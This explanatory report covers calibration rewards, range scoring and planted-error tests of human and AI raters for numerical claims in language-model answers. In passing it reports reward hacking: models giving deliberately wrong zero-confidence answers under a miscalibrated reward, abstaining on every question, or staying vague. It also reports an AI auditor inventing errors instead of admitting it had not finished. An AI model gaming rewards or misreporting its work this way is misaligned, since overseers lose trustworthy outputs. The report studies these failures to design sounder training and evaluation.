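A grader can tolerate small errors by accepting any figure close enough to the truth. OpenAI's SimpleQA, a widely used set of short factual questions, originally told its AI grader to require every significant figure in the reference answer. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, replaced that rule with a margin for each question:

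| Kind of number | Accepted margin | Share of numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Small counts and exact quantities | None | 44% |
| Medium-sized quantities, roughly 51 to 10,000 | About 1% | 42% |
| Very large quantities, above 10,000 | About 5% | 6% |
| Codes, identifiers and errors | Not applicable | 8% |

Under the old rule, a model that answered that Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,532 visitors in 2018 was marked wrong because the reference answer was 2,111,578. The new rule accepts any figure between 2,006,000 and 2,217,157.

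Such margins stop graders from punishing sensible rounding, but they give a model no reason to round. With a 5% margin, the model in the example above would pass 36% of the time with "3.74 million" and 31% of the time with "4 million", because the unrounded figure is its best estimate. Loose statements also get no credit. If the truth is 120,000, "around 100k" earns nothing, the same as not answering. To encourage rounding, the grader has to take the range from the model's answer, accept the answer if the truth lies inside that range, and give more credit for a narrower range.

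Some graders penalize rounding. *MaterialFigBENCH* (2026) asks models to read values from charts in materials science. For one question about a maximum load, GPT-4o typically answered 57,915 newtons, multiplying a stress of 450, read off a curve, by an area of 128.7. The graders accepted this answer because it rounds correctly to three significant figures. They rejected "58 kN" from OpenAI's o1 because it has only two, although nobody can read a curve precisely enough to justify the five in GPT-4o's answer.

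*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of financial spreadsheets, more sensibly requires full precision in the intermediate calculations but rounding in the final figures, to a level that conveys how certain they are. A rater should therefore object to extra digits in the conclusion but not in the intermediate calculations, where rounding would compound the errors.

### Proper scoring rules and RLCR

A model can attach a probability to its answer instead of rounding it. A scoring rule computes a score from the stated probability and the outcome, and the rule is *proper* if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. Under a proper rule, a model that overstates or understates its confidence scores lower on average.

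The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract it from an ordinary reward for correctness. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If the model states a confidence *q*, its reward is:

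- 1 − (q − 1)² for a correct answer
- −q² for a wrong one

Suppose the model answers "4 million" and is 70% sure. If it states 70%, it earns 0.91 when right and loses 0.49 when wrong, an average of 0.49. The average falls to 0.40 if it states 100% and to 0.45 if it states 50%. In general, if the model states a confidence of *q* and its true chance of being right is *s*, the average is s² − (q − s)². This is highest when *q* equals *s*, and it rises with *s*, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

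This reward is closely related to the quiz that Kalai and colleagues propose. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that averaging the quiz over many thresholds gives a proper scoring rule. Weighting each threshold *t* by 2(1 − t) gives exactly the RLCR reward.

Tan and colleagues show that the Brier part of the reward is safe only if its weight is no greater than that of correctness. If a team gives it twice the weight of correctness and the model is 30% sure of its best answer, an honest attempt averages −0.12, but a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0. In their experiments, models trained with unsafe rewards learned to give deliberately wrong answers on some questions.

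Damani and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If stated confidence is 70% on answers that are right half the time, the gap is 0.20.

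| | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error, same kind | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one point. Training with the ordinary reward made calibration on other tests worse than before training.

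These questions had one accepted wording, so the model couldn't improve its odds by being vague. If it could choose its own level of detail, the same reward would encourage vagueness. The highest average reward is s², where s is the chance that the answer is correct. That is close to zero for "3.74", 0.49 for "4", and 1 for "more than zero". A team that uses RLCR for quantities has to specify the level of detail in the question or also reward informativeness.

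A stated confidence also doesn't help a reader who sees only the figure. One solution is to have the model state its confidence in each rounding and show the reader the most precise rounding whose confidence is above a chosen threshold. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train models to list several answers, such as three possible diagnoses, with a confidence for each. The same format could hold "3.74", "3.7" and "4", though they did not try it with nested answers like these.

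### The Winkler score for ranges

The Winkler score applies the same idea to a range. For a range from *l* to *u* that should contain the truth with probability 1 − α, the score is:

- u − l, if the truth is inside
- (u − l) + (2/α) × the distance from the truth to the nearer end, if it is outside

Lower scores are better. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each unit by which the true value falls outside the range adds 20 to the score. If the model gives a range of 3.08 to 4.40 and the true value is 4.50, the score is the range's width plus the penalty, or 1.32 + 20 × 0.10 = 3.32. The table shows the average score of several ranges if the model's belief about missed appointments is sound.

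| Range, in millions | Average Winkler score |
|---|---|
| 3.70 to 3.78 | 5.70 |
| 3.08 to 4.40 | 1.65 |
| 3 to 4.5 | 1.69 |
| 2 to 5.5 | 3.50 |
| 0 to 10 | 10.00 |

The best range runs from 3.08 to 4.40, which leaves a 5% chance on each side. But "3 to 4.5" scores almost as well, so a model can round the ends of its range to numbers a reader can remember. It would score much worse with a range narrower than its knowledge supports.

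In the raw score, a question about billions outweighs a thousand questions about single digits. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) avoids this by taking logarithms first, so that a miss by a given percentage gets the same penalty at any size. The logarithmic version cannot handle zero or negative quantities.

One study tested 11 models on 1,000 forecasting questions, asking for 90% ranges and providing a tool for searching older news. No model's ranges contained the truth 90% of the time, though later models may do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, and DeepSeek v3.2 was last at 61.5%. All the models gave wider ranges when their estimates were worse, which suggests that the widths partly reflected the models' uncertainty, but the ranges were still too narrow. The problem was worst for large numbers. Most models' ranges contained more than 80% of answers between 1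 and 10, but fewer than 65% of those above 100,000.

A team can correct a model's ranges without retraining it. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked small models for 99% ranges on rough estimation questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The ranges contained the truth only about 65% of the time. The researchers then measured, on separate questions with known answers, how far each range would have to stretch to reach the truth, and picked a margin large enough for 99% of them. Widening every new range by that margin at both ends brought coverage close to 99% and cut the Winkler score by 54% to 62%, depending on the model.

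Other researchers use a related score as a training reward for numerical answers. In *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026), the model answers the same question several times, and the reward treats the answers as one spread of predictions. Each answer earns credit if removing it would make the spread worse. An answer far from the truth can therefore earn more than a nearer one if it keeps the spread from being too narrow. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) describes training a model to predict how much faster a program will run. The method divides the possible speed-ups into bands and gives a smaller penalty for predicting a neighbouring band than a distant one. Both methods improve the model's predictions, but someone still has to turn them into a rounded figure for the reader.

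### Over-wide ranges and excessive hedging

A reward that counts only how often the truth falls inside a range is easy to exploit, because the range from zero to infinity contains every positive quantity. The Winkler score prevents this by penalising wide ranges. Ghosh and Devarakonda (2026), in *FinBench*, describe it as penalising both "cowardice" and "recklessness". Their pilot covers only 33 forecasts, so it illustrates the score without showing much about the models.

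Vague wording is harder to score than a wide range. Ellinger and Groh compared their models with a dummy that gave only generic answers, such as "an author" when asked who somebody was. Their rule ranked any correct answer above a refusal, and any refusal above a wrong answer. The dummy won more often than it lost against every model, trained or not. Its answers were almost useless but rarely wrong, and the rule put avoiding errors ahead of detail. A rating team that tells its raters to "prefer the answer with fewer errors" could get the same result.

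Training can also lead a model to abstain on every question. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes rewarding a model for using a fallback, such as abstaining, when it is unsure. On competition mathematics, one model's error rate fell from about 79% to 9%, while its success rate dropped by only about 3 points. But a smaller model trained with a standard method abstained on every training question. With the paper's method, it abstained on 58% of questions and answered 21% correctly.

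One protection is to penalise correct answers given with too little confidence. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a confidence cut-off that accepts as many answers as possible without exceeding an error rate the developer is willing to tolerate. A correct answer receives a positive reward above the cut-off and a negative one below it. If the cut-off is 50%, for example, a correct answer with a stated confidence of 70% gains 0.04 and one with 30% loses 0.04. A model trained this way can't gain by attaching low confidence to all its correct answers.

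In practice, raters can ask whether the user could act on the answer. A health ministry can plan around "between 3 and 4.5 million" but not "between 0 and 100 million". Replacing the number with a word such as "many" is no safer, because readers differ about what it means. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites research in which speakers tended to prefer expressing uncertainty in words, while listeners preferred numbers.

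### When nobody knows the answer

All of these rewards eventually require the truth. Computing the Brier score requires knowing whether the answer was right, and computing the Winkler score requires the actual quantity. For an unverifiable number, the rater has neither, so a team has to find a substitute or train on other questions.

Agreement between a model's answers is the easiest substitute to obtain, and Ellinger and Groh's method relies on it. Agreement measures the model's confidence, which should determine how much it rounds. But a model that has learned a false figure will repeat it 20 times out of 20, and will then be trained to state it without rounding.

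Developers can check forecasts once the outcomes are known. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes training on forecasting questions whose outcomes are already known, with the Brier score as the main reward. The developer has to keep later information away from the model, or it will learn to look up the result. A single outcome is also weak evidence of how good a forecast was. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, point out that about 30% of the events a well-calibrated model rates at 70% will not happen, so only a large number of forecasts can show whether 70% was an honest estimate.

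A team can also hide evidence it already has. Damani and colleagues did this by removing paragraphs, and a team could do the same with figures. It might take a clinic's booking records, show the model only one month of them, and ask for the yearly number of missed appointments. The team has the correct number, but the model must estimate it, much as it must when a user asks about private data. A model that gives a sensible range should score better than one that multiplies the month's count by 12 and reports every digit.

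For questions that can be looked up, but only slowly, the team can pay for a thorough check of a random sample and score only those answers. This costs more per answer than ordinary rating, but unlike thousands of hurried approvals, a few hundred careful checks give the true outcomes needed for the scoring rule.

### Does the training carry over?

All these substitutes assume that habits learned on questions with answers will carry over to questions without them. The results so far are encouraging but incomplete. Training with RLCR nearly halved a model's calibration error on six tests it had not trained on, but the remaining error of 0.21 was seven times its error on familiar questions.

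Ellinger and Groh also tested their models on three sets of questions outside the training topics, including common misconceptions, where answers have no neat levels. All four models still gave coarser answers more often when the original model had been less confident. Whether the answers improved depended on the model. On new kinds of factual question, Qwen's accuracy rose from 20% to 53%, but Gemma often gave a wrong answer where the original model had said "I don't know". That accounted for 916 of the 1,103 cases in which the original answer was better. The researchers suspect that Gemma answered too readily because only 16 of the 20 samples had to agree, but they did not try other thresholds.

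Neither study tests quantities that nobody can verify, and no study could do so directly, because measuring calibration requires knowing the true values. The correction that Epstein and colleagues applied is guaranteed only when the new questions resemble the ones used to set the margin. Xu et al. note that nobody has tested whether the skills of one forecasting model, trained on questions made from news, carry over to expert tournaments or real-money betting.

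Leaving a whole kind of number out of training can help a team estimate how reliable a model's ranges are for figures the team cannot check. It could train the model on populations and prices, then test it on medical rates, for which the team also has the answers. If the model's 90% ranges contain the truth 88% of the time for prices but only 60% of the time for medical rates, its ranges for a clinic's private records probably need widening too.

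## Testing a protocol with planted wrong numbers

A team can test how many wrong figures its raters accept by planting some in their ordinary work and counting how many they miss. Without a test, the team may not know, even if its guidelines include every rule described so far.

### Building the test

The team starts with answers whose figures someone has carefully verified, and changes one figure in some of them. Suppose an answer correctly says that patients of a certain hospital group missed 7.2% of appointments in 2024 (an invented fact). The team could alter it in several ways:

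| Alteration | Planted version |
|---|---|
| Change by 10% | 7.9% of appointments in 2024 |
| Double | 14.4% of appointments in 2024 |
| Multiply by ten | 72% of appointments in 2024 |
| Wrong year | 7.2% of appointments in 2019 |
| Wrong group | 7.2% of dental appointments in 2024 |

Each alteration needs its own miss rate, because a protocol may catch nearly every tenfold error and hardly any wrong years. The test then runs as follows:

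1. **Confirm that the new claim is false.** The rate in 2019 might also have been 7.2%.
2. **Adjust any figures that depend on the altered one.** Otherwise a rater can catch the error with a calculator, and the test measures arithmetic instead of source-checking.
3. **Confirm that a careful rater could expose the error** with the tools and time allowed. If not, a miss says nothing about the rater.
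4. **Give each rater either the altered or the original version, at random.** The originals measure false alarms.
5. **Plant one error per answer.** A rater who finds one will look harder at the rest.
6. **Record the verdict on the figure itself, and the minutes spent.** A rater may mark down an answer for its tone without noticing the number.
7. **Keep ratings of altered answers out of the training data.**

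The team should also delete the source from some correct figures, to see whether raters choose "no support found". Missing information can be harder to notice than wrong information. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, and all the reviewers together caught 93. The seven errors that every reviewer missed were all deletions.

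### The miss rate and its margin of error

If raters accept 130 of 200 planted errors, the miss rate is 65%. The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200) = 0.066

The true rate is therefore probably between 58% and 72%.

Comparing two protocols takes more data, because both miss rates are uncertain. Suppose the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from m₁ to m₂ (80% power), using the usual 5% significance level. The number of planted errors it needs for each protocol is roughly:

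n = 7.85 × [m₁(1 − m₁) + m₂(1 − m₂)] / (m₁ − m₂)²

For a drop from 65% to 50%, this gives 167 per protocol, and a slightly more exact formula gives 170. Detecting a drop to 35% would take only about 40, but detecting a drop to 60% would take almost 1,500, which is more than most teams can manage.

These formulas assume that verdicts are independent, but verdicts by the same rater are correlated because some raters are more careful than others. Suppose ten raters judge 20 planted errors each, and the correlation between two verdicts by the same rater is 0.1. The variance is then 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large. The margin of error grows from 6.6 points to about 11, and the comparison needs nearly 500 planted errors per protocol instead of 170. Using more raters with fewer planted errors each reduces the effect of this correlation.

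### How false alarms can reverse the choice

Suppose a new protocol cuts the miss rate to 50%, but its raters also reject many correct figures. Each protocol gets 200 planted errors and 200 correct figures, and each accepted figure earns a 1-point bonus.

| | Old protocol | New protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors accepted | 130 (65%) | 100 (50%) |
| Correct figures rejected | 10 (5%) | 70 (35%) |
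| 1 − f − m | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Penalty at which a wrong figure gains nothing | 1.86 | 1.00 |
| Average reward for a correct figure at that penalty | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Minutes per answer | 6 | 9 |

The new protocol catches more errors but is worse for training. Under either protocol, the team can set the penalty so that invented figures gain no points on average, but a correct figure then earns an average of 0.86 points under the old protocol and only 0.30 under the new one. Training with the new protocol would therefore encourage correct figures much less.

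The new protocol is also slow. If every answer contained one wrong figure, a rater would catch 3.5 an hour with the old protocol and 3.3 with the new one.

The choice would be different if the new protocol's false alarm rate were 10%. The value of 1 − f − m would then be 0.40, and a correct figure would earn 0.80 points at the break-even penalty, slightly less than under the old protocol. But the old protocol depends on a penalty of 1.86, which the team would have to raise if training made errors harder to catch.

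### Planted errors in scientific papers

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes a randomised trial of training for reviewers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Some of the 607 reviewers attended a workshop, some received a self-taught course, and a control group had no training. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers, and sent all three to every reviewer over the study period.

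A later paper, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first test paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed between 67% and 71%. They were less rushed than chatbot raters. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review of such trials, gives the average time per paper as 108.5 minutes without training and 116.9 with it.

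According to ASAPbio, a group that works on scientific publishing, both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the control group after training, but the benefit had disappeared six months later. Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. A rating team should therefore repeat its test some months after training its raters, and check whether they have become more accurate or merely stricter. The *BMJ* errors were problems such as biased randomisation, so the results don't show how well the reviewers check figures.

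Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors, some of them numerical, in 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 recent machine learning papers. They made one clean and three altered copies of each paper. The 45 numerical errors in each field ranged from a small mismatch between the abstract and the main text to percentages that added up to more than 100. The table shows the share of these errors caught by some of the twelve AI reviewers.

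| AI reviewer | Instructions | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | One sentence | 42% | 42% |
| Claude Code | Detailed | 91% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 13% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Detailed | 58% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | Detailed | 80% | 91% |

Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs, was tested with two sets of instructions, using the same model and tools each time. It wrote scripts to check the numbers in the astrophysics papers when given detailed instructions, but just read each paper and replied when given a single sentence. This is good evidence that a protocol can matter as much as the rater's ability. But most of the planted numbers conflicted with something else in the paper, so a reviewer could find them without a source. A reviewer can't find an isolated wrong figure in a chatbot's answer this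 way, because nothing else in the answer conflicts with it.

Zubeldia and colleagues also report false positive rates below 10% for most of the reviewers. This is the share of a reviewer's objections that were false, whereas the false alarm rate is the share of correct figures that the reviewer objected to. If a reviewer's only objections are to 10 of 1,000 correct figures, the false positive rate is 100% and the false alarm rate is 1%.

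A one-sentence instruction helped less in an experiment with two older open models. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 papers and confirmed that each was detectable. Asking the models to cross-check figures and claims raised detection from 12.1% to 22.2%. The experiment counted only detections, so false alarms may have increased too.

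AI raters also need testing on the amount of text they will handle in practice. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues, 2026), a language model found 50% of planted errors in single documents, but only 2.8% in large batches. It listed errors that weren't in any of the documents, such as a "telepathic squirrel", instead of reporting that it had failed to finish.

### Hidden test items in paid labelling

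Companies that pay people online to label data have long mixed in items with known answers, often called gold questions, mainly to find careless workers. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of such items should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, so someone who labels 400 items would get 20. With 20 planted errors and a miss rate of 65%, the margin of error for one rater is about 21 percentage points. Twenty items are therefore enough to identify a rater who accepts almost everything, but too few to rank the others.

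Workers learn to recognise the test items. If the pool is small, the items repeat, and *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that workers can identify them collectively. Workers can also exploit clues unrelated to the task. In *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms*, Naderi and Cutler (2025) retested 26 suspicious workers who compared video clips, and 15 passed until the researchers stopped file size from revealing the better clip.

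Raters might recognize a planted number by an odd font, a missing link or a recent edit. The team should pass the unaltered answers through the same editing software, use each planted error only once per rater, and retire errors that raters discuss. It can also keep a second, secret set of errors. If raters do much better on the regular set than on the secret one, they have probably learned to spot the regular set.

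Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, studied test items for people who compare chatbot answers. They conclude that these items should have highly certain answers and look like ordinary items. Planted wrong figures make better test items than most preference judgments, because sensible raters can disagree about which answer is clearer but not about whether a table contains the figure 7.2%.

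### Why people miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%.

Psychologists offer several explanations for why people miss rare targets. People who rarely find a target stop searching sooner, and they may also want stronger evidence before they report one or look less at the features that would reveal it. A rater who has approved 50 figures in a row could do all of these things, though the experiments used letters and pictures, not numerical claims.

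Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a remedy that resembles planted errors. People searched for a T among Ls, and 10% of the displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays that always contained a T, and telling people afterwards where it was, helped them find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms did not rise, although bursts of frequent targets had increased them in an earlier experiment, described in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

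The benefit applied only to the kind of target in the extra displays. In another experiment, people looked for both Ts and Os. When all the extra displays contained one letter, people did not find more of the other. A team that plants only tenfold errors may therefore make its raters better at catching those errors but not wrong years.

Choosing what share of answers to plant errors in is therefore a compromise between rating time and realistic conditions. Suppose 5% of ordinary answers contain a wrong figure, and each answer takes six minutes to rate. If the team plants errors in half of all answers, raters will get through 170 planted errors in 34 hours, but they will be unusually alert and the measured miss rate will be too low. If it plants errors in 5% of answers, conditions will be much closer to normal work, but reaching 170 will take 340 hours.

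Planting errors at about the natural rate is a reasonable starting point, and the rate must be the same for both protocols. The team should also keep planting errors after the comparison ends, because raters may become less alert if the errors stop. Airports in many countries do something similar, using software to insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

### Are planted errors too easy?

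The AI models caught nearly all of the errors in Litvak's first set, so he had to write harder ones. *FLAWS* (2025) describes an automatic version of this process, in which two models wrote errors and several filters removed invalid or easy ones. 39% of one model's errors and 7% of the other's passed the filters. A miss rate therefore depends partly on how hard to catch the team makes its errors.

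In *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to mark the wrong words in long descriptions of images. Some descriptions contained mistakes that Gemini 3 Pro had made by itself, and others contained mistakes the researchers had planted. For wrong numbers, GPT-5.4 found 63% of the planted words but only 13% of the natural ones. The planted errors were much easier to find even though the researchers had removed those that another model could spot without seeing the image.

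However, the models ranked in nearly the same order on both kinds of error. The rank correlation for the share of wrong words found was 0.95, where 1 means an identical order. If the same holds for rating protocols, planted errors can show which of two protocols is better, even though the miss rate they give may be far too low. This is quite uncertain, because Wang and colleagues ranked AI models with very different abilities, and two versions of a rating protocol may differ much less.

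There is some evidence that planted errors resemble real ones. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector only on false statements that a language model had inserted into reviews of scientific papers. The detector then found every false statement that experts had marked in a set of real reviews. This result does not rule out many false alarms, but the detector could not have found all those statements if the planted errors had nothing in common with the real ones.

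The best safeguard is to reuse the model's own mistakes. When careful checkers find a wrong figure in an ordinary answer, the team can show that answer, unchanged, to raters who haven't seen it. These errors take more work to collect, so a team might use 50 of them alongside 200 planted ones. If raters miss 65% of the planted errors and 85% of the natural ones, the team should use the 85% rate to set penalties.

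### Counting unsupported figures before and after training

A protocol can help raters catch more planted errors without changing how a model trained on their ratings behaves. The ratings may carry too little weight in the reward, or the model may switch to kinds of unsupported figures that raters still accept. None of the planted-error studies above trained a chatbot on the reviewers' verdicts, so they can't show how often this happens.

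The team can measure the new protocol's effect on the model's answers with a few hundred questions kept out of training. It collects answers from the model before training, from a copy trained on ratings from the old protocol, and from a copy trained on ratings from the new one. The team needs the old-protocol copy because any further training may change how often the model uses numbers. Checkers with plenty of time, who don't know which model wrote which answer, then decide whether each figure has a source, a derivation or a label as an estimate.

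Invented results might look like this:

| Average per answer | Before training | Old protocol | New protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| All figures | 4.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Unsupported figures | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Supported or labelled figures | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Share unsupported | 40% | 50% | 20% |

Here the new protocol removed most of the unsupported figures and kept the supported ones. If supported figures had fallen to 0.5 per answer, that would have meant the model had learned to avoid numbers. The unsupported share can mislead by itself, because an average of eight figures per answer, 1.6 of them unsupported, would also give 20% without any drop in unsupported figures from before training.

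The checkers need a fixed rule for what counts as one figure. Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium* that how an evaluator splits an answer into claims determines the denominator of the score. Counting "46 of 250 (18.4%)" as three figures instead of one would raise the clinic answer's total from four unsupported figures to six.

A few hundred questions are usually enough. If the difference between the two trained models has a standard deviation of 2 figures across questions, 300 questions give a margin of error of about 0.23 figures per answer. That margin does not cover chance differences between training runs, so the team should train more than one copy with each protocol if possible.

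Finally, the team should plant a fresh set of errors in the newly trained model's answers. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training made wrong answers harder for people to catch, so a miss rate measured on the old model's answers may be out of date.
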